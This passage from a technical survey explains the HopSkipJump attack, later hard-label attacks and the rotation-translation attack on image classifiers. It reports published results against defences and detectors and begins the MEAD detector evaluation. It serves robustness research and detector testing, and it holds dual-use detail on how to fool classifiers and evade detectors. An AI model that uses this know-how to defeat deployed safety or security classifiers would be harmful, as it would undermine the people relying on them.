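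The direction estimate corrects for an uneven split. From B probes u<sub>1</sub>, …, u<sub>B</sub>, the attacker computes

v = 1/(B − 1) · Σ<sub>b</sub> (φ(z + δu<sub>b</sub>) − φ̄) u<sub>b</sub>,

where φ̄, the baseline, is the average of all B answers. Say that eight of ten probes return a wrong label and two return the right one. The average answer is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6, so the eight common answers get a weight of 0.4 each and the two rare ones get −1.6. The rare answers carry more information and count four times as much. If all ten answers agree, every weight is zero. Without the baseline, the attacker would add up ten random directions and jump along the result.

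Chen and colleagues prove that the baseline reduces the random error of the estimate when the split is uneven enough. With 100 probes, this means more uneven than roughly 55 to 45.

### How many queries it takes

For a 32×32 colour picture, d is 3,072 and the search tolerance under ℓ2 is 3,072<sup>−3/2</sup>, or about 1/170,000. Seventeen halvings reach only 1/131,072, so each search takes 18 queries. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many numbers but needs only 26 queries per search.

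HopSkipJump uses most of its queries to estimate directions. Chen and colleagues use 100√t probes at iteration t, or 100 at the first iteration, 200 at the fourth and 316 at the tenth. The first ten iterations take about 2,250 probes, 180 queries for binary searches and at least ten for jumps, about 2,440 in total. At the same rates, an attacker with 1,000 queries completes five iterations and an attacker with 20,000 completes about 43.

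Even 100 probes give a rough direction. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, analyse a very similar estimate, built from the signs of q perpendicular probes. The squared cosine of its angle with the true gradient averages

((2/π)(q − 1) + 1) / d.

HopSkipJump's random probes are nearly perpendicular because the space has so many dimensions. With 100 probes and an image of 3,072 numbers, the formula gives a cosine of about 0.14, an angle of 82 degrees. A single random direction would typically give 0.018. On an ImageNet picture, 100 probes give only about 0.02, or 89 degrees, so large pictures need many more queries even though their size barely affects the binary search.

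### What the theorems assume

Chen and colleagues prove one theorem about the bias of the estimate and another about the convergence of the whole loop. The bias theorem assumes that z lies exactly on the boundary and that the gradient of S changes at a limited rate L nearby. It concerns the average of the estimate over endless repetitions. The cosine of the angle between this average and the true gradient is at least

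1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S(z)‖²).

The bias disappears as δ shrinks, and the factor d² explains why the probes have to shrink in proportion to 1/d. The theorem does not cover the random error in any one estimate, which accounts for most of those 82 degrees.

The convergence theorem covers a more idealized attack than the one people run. It assumes a classifier with two classes and an attacker who can read the exact gradient. S must be twice differentiable, and its gradient must change at a limited rate and be bounded away from zero on the boundary. The step at iteration t must equal the current distance from the original input times t<sup>−q</sup>, with q strictly between ½ and 1. Under these conditions, the attack approaches a point where the line from the original input meets the boundary at a right angle.

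The nearest adversarial example is such a point, but so is any local minimum, a point closer to the original image than its neighbours are. Chen and colleagues suspect that targeted attacks, which start from an arbitrary photograph, sometimes get stuck in a bad local minimum. The step size they use, the distance divided by √t, corresponds to q = ½, which is just outside the range the theorem covers, but it worked best of the schedules they tried.

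### The original results

The 2019 experiments compared HopSkipJump with Boundary Attack and with Opt Attack, which searches over directions from the original image. The table gives median ℓ2 distances for two ResNets. The CIFAR-10 results come from 1,000 images and the ImageNet results from only 100.

| Data and goal | Queries | Boundary Attack | Opt Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 1,000 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 0.56 |
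| | 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| | 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | 1,000 | 36.86 | 33.60 | 9.75 |
| | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, one chosen label | 1,000 | 87.49 | 84.38 | 71.99 |
| | 20,000 | 40.92 | 53.78 | 10.95 |

On CIFAR-10, a distance of 0.56 means that each color value typically changes by 2.6 out of 255 brightness steps, which is hard to see. HopSkipJump's advantage over Boundary Attack is largest at small query budgets. By 20,000 queries, Boundary Attack's images are only about twice as far from the original as HopSkipJump's. Under ℓ∞, about 70% of HopSkipJump's CIFAR-10 images were within 8/255 of the original after 1,000 queries, while Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do as well.

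Targeted attacks were much harder. On CIFAR-10, targeted HopSkipJump matched good white-box attacks after 5,000 to 10,000 queries, but on ImageNet it still trailed them after 25,000.

A rough comparison with Square Attack shows how much harder an attack is without scores. Square Attack needed 73 queries on average to fool a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. After 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump's median ℓ∞ distance on the same type of network was 0.057, so fewer than half of its images were within that limit. *RLGPA* (2026), a paper on decision-based attacks that change few pixels, does not use score-based attacks as like-for-like baselines for query counts, because they get more information from the model. That seems right, since the gap measures what a service gains by hiding its scores, not which attack is better designed.

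### Defended models and random answers

Chen and colleagues also attacked three defences on handwritten digits, counting an attack as successful if it changed the picture by at most 0.3 in ℓ∞ or 3.0 in ℓ2. The first was defensive distillation, which masks gradients by training a second network to reproduce the output probabilities of a first. Under ℓ∞, HopSkipJump succeeded on 86% of pictures with 1,000 queries and on 99% with 50,000. The masking had little effect on the number of queries the attack needed.

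An adversarially trained network (one trained on adversarial examples) resisted the attack far better. With 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0% of pictures, reducing accuracy to 87.58%. BIM, a gradient attack much like PGD, succeeded on 7.4%. This gap is a sign of slight gradient masking, as were AutoAttack's later results on Madry's MNIST model.

The third defence, region-based classification, randomly samples points from a small cube around the picture and returns their majority label. Far from the boundary, repeating a query always returns the same label, but close to it the label can change.

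One misleading answer makes a binary search discard the half of the interval that contains the boundary, and later queries can't recover it. For a 28×28-pixel digit image, searching to the usual ℓ2 tolerance takes 15 queries. If the last eight fall in a zone where one answer in ten is misleading, the chance that all eight are correct is 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or 43%.

HopSkipJump became unstable on this defence, so Chen and colleagues raised the search tolerance to 0.01. The search then takes seven queries and omits those last eight. However, the starting point can be 220 times further from the boundary than before, so the probes must be larger to reach across the gap, which increases bias. With this change, the attack still succeeded on 82% of pictures under ℓ∞ and 93% under ℓ2 with 2,000 queries. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, it did about as well as a white-box attack designed for random defences.

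Random answers do much less damage to the direction estimate than to the binary search. If one answer in ten flips at random, the average signal along the true direction falls to 80% of its strength but keeps its direction, and about 1.6 times as many probes make up for the loss. So a tester who runs HopSkipJump with its default settings on a randomised defence may mistake a failure of the binary search for robustness. One remedy is to repeat each search query and take the most common answer, though this requires more queries.

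The attack also works where no gradient exists. Chen and colleagues set each pixel to black or white using a brightness threshold, then passed the result to a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. With the threshold at half brightness, HopSkipJump reached a median ℓ2 distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while Boundary Attack was at 5 after 25,000. None of the theorems' smoothness assumptions hold for this model, so the theorems can't explain the result.

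HopSkipJump depends on useful answers near the decision boundary. Chen and colleagues name two obstacles to getting them: an extra "unknown" label for uncertain inputs, and a service that limits queries there.

### Outputs that sit on the edge

The attack finishes with a binary search, so its output lies just on the wrong side of the boundary, where the two highest scores are almost equal. A picture of a ship might end with 0.452 for aeroplane and 0.451 for ship.

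HopSkipJump's outputs lie close to the decision boundary, so a detector that flags pictures with low confidence, or with a small gap between the top two scores, should catch them very easily. Detectors that blur the picture or add noise and check whether the label changes should too, since almost any disturbance can push such a picture back across the boundary. A high AUROC for one of these detectors may only reflect that the attack stopped near the boundary. An attacker can continue past it to get a more confident mistake, at a slightly larger distance from the original picture.

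The opposite error is possible too. PGD keeps perturbing the input until it has used its whole budget, so it often produces a wrong label with high confidence. A detector trained on PGD's outputs may have learned to detect overconfident mistakes, which HopSkipJump doesn't produce. Square Attack falls in between, because it stops as soon as the label changes but doesn't then search for the exact boundary.

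Saving the pictures can also distort a test, because an ordinary image file stores only whole brightness steps. On CIFAR-10, the median distance of 0.13 after 20,000 queries corresponds to a typical change of 0.6 of a step per pixel value. Saving deletes every change smaller than half a step and rounds the others, which can easily restore the right label. A tester should query the classifier again with the saved file before counting the picture as adversarial.

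### Later decision-based attacks

Researchers have published many attacks of this kind since 2019, and *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) sorts them into boundary search and ray search. Boundary search moves from one picture on the boundary to the next, as HopSkipJump does. Ray search measures how far from the original the label changes in a given direction, and looks for the direction where that distance is shortest. The attacker can compare a new direction with the old one in a single query, by testing the picture at the old distance in the new direction. If its label is wrong, the boundary is closer that way.

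Some boundary-search attacks save queries by assuming that the boundary is nearly flat. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) explains the geometry behind two of them, SurFree and CGBA. The line from the original to the nearest point of a flat boundary meets the boundary at a right angle. Lines drawn from any other point on a semicircle to the two ends of its diameter also meet at a right angle. So if the attacker chooses a plane containing the original and the current boundary picture, and draws a semicircle in it with those two pictures at the ends of the diameter, the semicircle crosses a flat boundary at the point in that plane nearest the original. In the two-number example, the semicircle on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 3) crosses the boundary at (1, 0), the boundary point nearest the original. SurFree chooses the plane using a random direction, and CGBA chooses it using an estimate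 of the gradient.

QEBA keeps HopSkipJump's loop but draws its probes from a much smaller space, for example one that contains only smooth changes. This can help because the formula for the cosine has d in the denominator. The gain depends on whether the smaller space contains a useful part of the gradient.

Xu and colleagues compared many of these attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The table gives mean ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, a convolutional network, and Swin, a vision transformer. The last two rows show their own ray-search attacks. ARS-OPT-S uses momentum, carrying over part of its earlier movement, and draws its probes from a smaller space. PARS-OPT adds gradients from two other networks that the attacker controls.

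| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| GeoDA | 20.12 | 9.69 | 36.92 | 19.12 |
| SurFree | 38.48 | 13.82 | 34.28 | 13.06 |
| QEBA | 16.54 | 3.66 | 31.11 | 7.02 |
| CGBA-H | 15.12 | 4.10 | 29.24 | 7.81 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
| PARS-OPT | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

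HopSkipJump performs far worse than the best attacks, especially at 2,000 queries, so a detector test that gives it one or two thousand queries on large images uses a weak attack by current standards. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) named CGBA and its variant CGBA-H the state of the art. CGBA-H still beats ARS-OPT-S on Inception-v4 at 2,000 queries, but loses to it on Swin at both query budgets.

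Three later attacks, GeoDA (which also relies on a nearly flat boundary), Evolutionary and AHA, beat HopSkipJump on Inception-v4 at 10,000 queries but lose to it on Swin. Attacks tuned on convolutional networks may depend on properties that transformers lack.

Under ℓ∞, the strongest competing attacks don't estimate gradients. RayS tries only directions in which every pixel value changes by the same amount, up or down. These directions point to the corners of the ℓ∞ ball, which Square Attack also searches. RayS flips the signs in one block of the picture at a time and keeps the flip if the boundary gets closer. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested RayS and HopSkipJump on 200 ImageNet pictures with ResNet-50, a limit of 0.05 and up to 5,000 queries. RayS succeeded on all of them and HopSkipJump on 21%. On an adversarially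 trained ImageNet network with 1,000 queries, RayS succeeded on 44.5% and HopSkipJump on 10.5%.

The 21% is hard to reconcile with the original experiments, in which HopSkipJump's median ℓ∞ distance on ResNet-50 was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so more than half of the images were well within 0.05. In Liu and colleagues' test, the success rate was 20% at 300 queries and then hardly changed, while Chen and colleagues saw the distance fall by 70% between 1,000 and 5,000 queries. An attack that stops improving so early was probably run with unsuitable settings, perhaps ones meant for a different norm. RayS may well be the better ℓ∞ attack, but this comparison exaggerates the difference.

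*Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) uses a copy of the classifier instead of searching the boundary. The attacker trains this small copy on 300 labelled pictures, attacks it with gradients and submits the result to the real classifier. If the real classifier still labels the picture correctly, the attacker adds it to the training set, narrows the search area and tries again. Chistyakova and Pautov prove that this finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds, assuming the copy can match the real classifier's labels on all its training pictures with some margin of confidence.

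## The rotation-translation attack: moving the image instead of adding to it

Square Attack and HopSkipJump change pixel values without moving the pixels. The rotation-translation attack instead rotates the whole image by a few degrees and shifts it by a few pixels, searching for a combination that causes a misclassification. The version described here comes from *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017). Some papers call this attack the spatial transformation attack (STA).

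### The transformation

The attack has three parameters: an angle θ, a horizontal shift δu and a vertical shift δv. With the centre of the picture as the origin, a pixel at (u, v) moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° in either direction and shifts of about 10% of the image's width, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and MNIST and 24 on their 299-pixel ImageNet images. A 30° rotation barely moves a pixel near the centre of a CIFAR-10 image, but it moves a corner pixel, 21.9 pixels from the centre, by 2 × 21.9 × sin 15°, or about 11.3 pixels.

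Rotated or shifted pixels rarely land exactly on the pixel grid. For each pixel of the new image, the software therefore finds the matching point in the old one and uses bilinear interpolation, which mixes the four pixels around that point and gives closer pixels more weight. If the point lies 0.3 of a pixel to the right of pixel A and 0.6 of a pixel below it, A gets a weight of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. The pixel to its right gets 0.12, the one below gets 0.42 and the diagonal one gets 0.18. This mixing blurs the image slightly.

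Rotating or shifting an image leaves parts of the frame empty, and Engstrom and colleagues filled these with black. A 30° rotation leaves about 15% of the frame black and moves an equal share of the original image out of view.

### Three ways to search

Grid search tries every combination of shifts and angle from a fixed list, and succeeds if any of them produces a wrong label. The original study used five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, so a full search takes 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 queries per image. On CIFAR-10 the shifts are −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels, and the angles are 2° apart.

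*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) compares the 775-point grid with one of 7,500 points. On three CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist the attack, the finer grid lowered accuracy by another 1.3 to 2.5 percentage points, so the coarse grid finds nearly all of the errors that the finer one does.

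Worst-of-k sampling draws k random transformations and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst. The queries don't depend on earlier answers, so the attacker could send all k transformed images at once. An attacker who only wants to cause an error needs only the classifier's predicted labels, both for this method and for grid search.

The gradient version needs the classifier's weights. Because the transformed image is interpolated, the attacker can compute how a slight increase in any of the three parameters (the angle and the two shifts) changes the loss. Engstrom and colleagues started from random parameters and took 200 steps of PGD, with a step size of 1% of each parameter's range.

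### How the limits compare with a norm ball

If a 32×32 colour picture is black on its left half and white on its right, shifting it one pixel to the right turns one column of 32 pixels from white to black, so 32 × 3 = 96 numbers change by 1 each. The new column on the left is black, so nothing changes there. The ℓ∞ distance is 1 and the ℓ2 distance is √96, or about 9.8. The shift is barely noticeable, but these distances are about 32 and 20 times the usual budgets of 8/255 and 0.5.

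A hard edge is an extreme case. If the picture instead brightens evenly from black to white across its 32 columns, the same shift changes nearly every value by 1/31, or 0.032, just over 8/255. An all-black picture doesn't change at all. The same shift can therefore cause a very large change or none in any norm, depending on the picture.

A norm ball, the set of all pictures within ε of the original, also contains pictures that no rotation or shift can make. Every value in a transformed picture is a weighted average of original values and black, so it can't exceed the highest original value in its colour channel. If that highest value is below 1, raising it by 1/255 gives a picture that is well inside the usual ℓ∞ ball but that the rotation-translation attack can't produce. Neither set contains the other, and a detector's score on one kind of attack can't be inferred from its score on the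 other.

The ball around a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions, while the set of rotations and shifts has three, so grid search is practical only for the rotations and shifts. With five values per parameter, their grid has 125 points, while a grid over the ball has 5<sup>3,072</sup>, a number with 2,148 digits.

Limits on angle and shift replace ε as the way to keep the correct label unchanged. A 6 rotated by 180° is a 9, so a classifier that changes its label after that rotation has made no mistake. Yang and colleagues suggest measuring the largest angle at which people still label pictures about as quickly as they label unrotated ones.

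### The results of 2017

The table gives the percentage accuracy of a small convolutional network on MNIST and of ResNets on the other two datasets, all with standard training. These models are old, so the figures don't describe current ones.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31 | 92.62 | 75.96 |
| One random transformation | 94.23 | 60.93 | 63.39 |
| Gradient version | 79.84 | 62.69 | 63.12 |
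| Worst of 10 | 73.32 | 20.13 | 47.83 |
| Grid, shifts only | 89.80 | 66.17 | 60.42 |
| Grid, rotations only | 70.98 | 24.71 | 44.98 |
| Grid, both | 26.02 | 2.80 | 31.42 |

Grid search cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.62% to 2.80%, and trying ten random transformations cut it to 20.13%. The gradient version, with full access to the network and 200 steps, only reduced accuracy to 62.69%, which is slightly worse for the attacker than one random transformation.

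Combining shifts and rotations causes more errors than the separate results suggest. On MNIST, the classifier errs on 10.2% of digits under the worst shift and on 29.0% under the worst rotation. Together, these groups contain at most 39.2% of the digits, but the joint search causes errors on 74.0%. The classifier therefore gets at least a third of the digits right under every shift alone and every rotation alone on the grid, but wrong under some combination of the two.

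Some pictures are also much more vulnerable than others. If every CIFAR-10 picture had the same 61% chance of surviving a random transformation, fewer than 1% would survive ten of them, but about 20% did. Engstrom and colleagues found that most pictures fail at only a small number of grid points, while a significant minority fail at 20% or more.

### Why the gradient is little help

In an invented example, the loss for one photograph is 0.3 upright, rises to 0.7 at 8°, falls to 0.4 at 14° and reaches 2.5 at 22°, where the label changes. A gradient attack that starts at 5° climbs to 8° and stops, because any small step from there lowers the loss. Grid search tests 22° regardless of the loss at 8°.

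Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift for individual pictures and found many such low peaks. These surfaces are non-concave, so gradient ascent can get stuck on a peak far below the highest one. The MNIST surfaces had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no useful direction. The angles that cause errors don't form one continuous range, so a classifier may be wrong at 12°, right at 18° and wrong again at 26°.

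The loss is also non-concave for pixel perturbations, but gradient attacks on pixels usually reach local maxima with similar loss wherever they start. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that gradient attacks work less well on rotations and translations because there are so few dimensions to search. An attacker who gets stuck in three dimensions has few other directions to try, while among 3,072 there is more likely to be one that still increases the loss.

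With rotations and shifts, gradient-free attacks beat gradient-based ones even against ordinary classifiers that have no defence. Their advantage is therefore not a warning sign of gradient masking, although it normally would be with other attacks.

The gradient version is also a weak test on its own. Yang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on transformations found with gradients. It kept 88.84% accuracy against the gradient version but only 64.26% against the grid version.

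### Does cropping explain the errors?

Rotating a picture cuts off its corners, so the classifier might fail only because part of the object has left the frame. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by adding a black margin wide enough to keep everything in view and training new classifiers on the enlarged pictures.

| Accuracy under grid search | CIFAR-10, cropped | CIFAR-10, margin | ImageNet, cropped | ImageNet, margin |
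|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts only | 66.17 | 83.38 | 60.42 | 28.03 |
| Rotations only | 24.71 | 12.44 | 44.98 | 23.81 |
| Both | 2.80 | 6.55 | 31.42 | 15.38 |

Cropping seems to explain much of the damage from shifts on CIFAR-10. It can't explain the rest, since even when nothing is cropped, the combined rotation and translation attack leaves only 6.55% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet classifier does worse than it does with cropping.

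Another control filled the empty areas with a mirror image of the picture instead of black. The standard CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy was 5.37% with mirrored filling and 8.08% with black. The 8.08% should match the 2.80% from the main experiment but doesn't, and Yang and colleagues measured 9.52% on a similar network. It is safer to say that accuracy fell below 10% than to rely on any exact number.

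The filling matters more for classifiers trained to resist the attack, because they partly learn to cope with the kind of filling they trained on. A classifier trained on rotations with black corners kept 59.87% accuracy under black filling but only 40.55% under mirrored filling. One trained with mirrored filling kept 41.46% under black filling and 53.95% under mirrored filling.

A detector could learn the same shortcut. Black wedges in the corners reveal that any picture has been rotated, but an attacker can remove them by filling the corners with mirrored pixels or cropping more tightly. Testing only with black filling doesn't show whether the detector recognises anything besides the wedges.

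### Pixel defences and combined attacks

Training on ℓ∞ perturbations gave little protection against rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained classifier kept 6.02% accuracy under grid search, compared with 2.80% for the standard one. On MNIST, adversarial training lowered accuracy under attack from 26.02% to 1.20%. Shifts alone reduced the adversarially trained MNIST classifier to 34.13%, while the standard one kept 89.80%.

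Engstrom and colleagues then ran PGD within an ℓ∞ limit on top of rotations and shifts, and the losses in accuracy were roughly additive. If a pixel attack lowers a classifier's accuracy by 20 points and a rotation lowers it by 30, the two together lower it by about 50. The losses can't keep adding once accuracy nears zero, but at moderate strengths a system that looks acceptable against each attack separately may fail against both at once.

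### Warping is a different attack

Xiao and colleagues published another spatial attack in 2018, which gives every pixel its own small displacement. A 32×32 picture has 1,024 pixels, so the attacker chooses 2,048 numbers instead of three. Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, write the goal, for a chosen wrong class t, as

minimise max<sub>i≠t</sub> f<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>w</sub>) − f<sub>t</sub>(x<sub>w</sub>) + τ · L<sub>flow</sub>(w).

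Here w is the list of displacements, x<sub>w</sub> is the warped picture and f<sub>i</sub> is the score for class i. The difference of scores is negative once class t has the highest score. L<sub>flow</sub> is large when neighbouring pixels move in different ways, and the attacker sets τ to control how much smoothness counts. The attack needs gradients from the classifier or from a substitute for it, so it is not as simple as random rotations.

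In Sun and colleagues' experiments, warping mostly rearranged pixels in small regions where colours change sharply, while rotation moves the overall shape. As they trained classifiers against stronger ℓ∞ pixel attacks on three image collections, accuracy under warping rose steadily, but accuracy under rotation and translation tended to fall.

The second trend is less certain than the first. Sun and colleagues used a gradient search over six parameters, which also allow scaling and shearing, and gradient searches can miss the worst rotations. The grid results on MNIST agree with theirs, but on CIFAR-10 the ℓ∞-trained classifier did slightly better than the standard one. Sun and colleagues also combined warping with the six-parameter transformation and report a much smoother loss surface, which should make the search easier but doesn't prove that it finds the worst rotation.

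Papers use "spatial" for both attacks, so a reader should check which one a detector faced. Success against local warping says little about rotation.

### Training against rotations

The obvious defence is to rotate and shift the training pictures at random. A stronger one samples ten random transformations of each picture and trains on whichever gives the highest loss, which takes roughly six times as long. Engstrom and colleagues also tried voting. The classifier labels several copies of the input picture, each randomly rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5%, and returns the most common label. The table gives accuracy under grid search.

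| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.02 | 2.80 | 31.42 |
| Random transformations | 95.79 | 58.90 | 32.90 |
| Worst of 10 | 97.32 | 69.17 | 52.76 |
| Worst of 10, training up to 40° | 97.88 | 71.15 | 50.23 |
| Worst of 10, training up to 40°, voting | 98.47 | 81.52 | 56.23 |

The defenses recover nearly all the lost accuracy on MNIST, and the best combination recovers most of it on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the best accuracy under attack was 56.45%, from combining voting with training on rotations up to 30°. This is almost 20 points below the standard classifier's accuracy on untouched pictures. Voting works poorly without that training. On the standard CIFAR-10 classifier, it raised accuracy under attack only to 7.85% and lowered accuracy on untouched pictures from 92.62% to 80.37%.

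Yang and colleagues improved the training by penalising any difference between the outputs for a picture and for its transformed version. In one form, the quantity to minimise is

ℓ(f(x′), y) + λ · D(f(x′), f(x)),

where x′ is a bad transformation of x, ℓ is the usual loss, D measures how far apart the two sets of class probabilities are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With worst-of-10 sampling, the penalty raised accuracy under the grid from 71.17% to 77.47% on CIFAR-10. A related version that found its transformations with gradients reached 78.93%. A search too weak to test a classifier can evidently still supply useful training examples.

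They also prove that robustness to rotations needn't reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to ignore the transformations. The proof relies on each picture belonging to exactly one family of rotated and shifted versions, all with the same correct label. Norm balls lack this property, since one blurry picture can lie within ε of both a ship and an aeroplane. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, accuracy on untouched pictures rose slightly with the new training, from 95.48% to 96.13%. On CIFAR-10 it fell by about two points, which the theorem doesn't rule out because it assumes unlimited data.

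Networks designed to handle rotation did badly without suitable training. One that repeats its filters at 90° rotations kept 16.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the attack, and 71.64% after training on random rotations.

Another approach is to estimate the transformation and undo it. *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (2025) adds a module for this to a vision transformer. Yang and colleagues had earlier tried it with a separate network. Their CIFAR-10 system reached 83.05% accuracy when they subtracted the estimated transformation from the attacker's and applied only the remainder to the original picture, but a defender has neither the original nor the attacker's parameters. When they applied the reverse transformation to the attacked picture, as a defender would have to, this second transformation added more empty space and accuracy was 44.88%.

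### Is a 30° rotation an attack at all?

One can object that tilted photographs are ordinary. Most training pictures are upright, so a classifier can fail on tilted ones because of a natural shift in the data, without anyone attacking it. Engstrom and colleagues themselves stress that such transformations occur in everyday use.

Unfamiliarity with rotated and shifted pictures explains only part of the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a random transformation lowers the standard classifier's accuracy by 32 percentage points, which unfamiliarity could explain, but the worst transformation lowers it by another 58. Training on random rotations and shifts removes the unfamiliarity and raises accuracy on randomly transformed pictures to 90.92%, slightly above the 90.02% on untouched ones. A grid search for the worst transformation still cuts accuracy to 58.90%. This 32-point drop comes from the search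 for the most harmful transformation and can't be explained by a lack of rotated training pictures.

The objection has more force against detectors. An adversarially rotated image and an ordinary photo taken at a tilt can have the same angle, blur and black corners, and differ only in whether the classifier errs. A detector that flags both will raise false alarms on ordinary photos. A test whose natural examples are all upright can't reveal this, so the tester should add randomly rotated pictures that the classifier labels correctly.

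### Measurements on newer models

Recent work mostly tests shifts and rotations separately. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) searched 169 whole-pixel shifts of up to 6 pixels in each direction on ImageNet pictures 224 pixels wide. Pixels shifted off one side reappeared on the other, so there were no blank edges to fill. The accuracy of XCiT-Small, a transformer with some convolutional layers, fell from 82.0% to 70.9%, and that of the smaller XCiT-Nano fell from 70.4% to 50.9%.

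Shifts can change a network's output partly because the network shrinks a picture by keeping only some positions, such as every second one, and a one-pixel shift changes which positions it keeps. Michaeli and Soudry filtered out fine detail before each such step and made the other layers respond consistently to shifts. The accuracy of their version of XCiT-Small fell only from 81.8% to 81.3%, but training took 487 hours instead of 69. Another design guaranteed the same label for every whole-pixel shift and lost no accuracy on a grid of those shifts, but it fell from 81.3% to 78.2% when the grid included half-pixel shifts. A defence can therefore pass a test because the grid contains only the shifts it was designed to handle.

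Resistance to shifts doesn't carry over to rotation. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) made convolutional networks more stable under shifts by averaging features over the whole picture, which discards their position. The gains were specific to shifts, and under rotation the unmodified network was more stable than one of the modified ones. *What DINO saw* (2026) reports a similar contrast for DINOv2, a vision transformer, in marking which pixels belong to which object. Its score was 0.762 on untouched pictures, 0.760 after a wrap-around shift and 0.456 after a quarter turn. A quarter turn is three times the attack's usual limit, so this result shows a weakness to rotation in general, but not necessarily to the attack.

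Models that answer questions about pictures also change their answers when the pictures are shifted or rotated. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) applied eight horizontal shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of 30° in each direction to 560 pictures. At least one shift changed the answer on 19% of pictures for GPT-4o and 17% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. At least one rotation changed it on 15% and 16%, respectively. Both models are now well behind the leading ones.

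For GPT-4o, each rotation changed about 8% of answers on average, so the two rotations mostly affected different pictures. A search over 31 angles would probably find many more changes. But shifting, cropping and rescaling also changed about 8% of answers per attempt, and such similar rates suggest that some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Repeating the question with the unaltered picture would show how many.

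In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) found similar rates on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, with about 17% of pictures affected by some shift and 17% by some rotation. Larger models were no steadier overall, although that comparison also includes pictures with misleading text written on them.

A rotation can change a model's answer without introducing a mistake. In one run by Wani and colleagues, two rotations of each of about 3,500 pictures turned 390 right answers wrong and 262 wrong answers right, a net loss of less than two points of accuracy. Rotation can also change the correct answer, as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' example of whether a squirrel is climbing up. They describe all these changes as non-adversarial. None of these figures comes from a joint search over angles and shifts, so they can't show whether a current model would resist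 the 775-point grid better than the CIFAR-10 classifier of 2017.

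## Five detectors tested against all three attacks: the MEAD evaluation

Each of the three attacks leaves its own traces. Square Attack covers a picture with stripes and squares, HopSkipJump stops just across the decision boundary, and the rotation-translation attack recalculates the pixels without adding a pattern. A detector that has learned to recognise one of these traces may miss the others. In *MEAD*, Granese and colleagues ran five detectors against all three attacks and several gradient attacks, on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The attacks target only the classifier and are not adapted to evade the detector.

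### What the five detectors measure

NSS, short for natural scene statistics, looks only at pixels. For every pixel value I it computes

(I − μ) / (σ + c),

where μ and σ are the average and the spread of the values nearby, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In ordinary photographs, a histogram of these numbers has a predictable shape, which added noise distorts. NSS describes the shape with a few numbers and passes them to a small trained classifier of its own. It never consults the image classifier, so it can't know whether that classifier has made a mistake.

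KD-BU combines kernel density with Bayesian uncertainty. Let φ(x) be the list of numbers that the classifier's last hidden layer computes for picture x. If the classifier labels x as an aeroplane, the detector compares φ(x) with the same numbers for the N aeroplanes x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>N</sub> in the training data:

K(x) = (1/N) Σ<sub>i</sub> exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x<sub>i</sub>)‖² / h²).

The constant h sets how quickly the influence of a training picture fades with distance. A low K means the supposed aeroplane doesn't resemble the known ones. To estimate uncertainty, KD-BU runs the classifier many times with some of its units randomly switched off and measures how much the output varies. A simple trained formula combines the two measurements into one suspicion score.

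LID, or local intrinsic dimensionality, also uses the classifier's hidden layers. It measures the distances r<sub>1</sub> ≤ … ≤ r<sub>k</sub> from a picture to its k nearest neighbours and computes

LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σ<sub>i</sub> ln(r<sub>i</sub>/r<sub>k</sub>)]<sup>−1</sup>.

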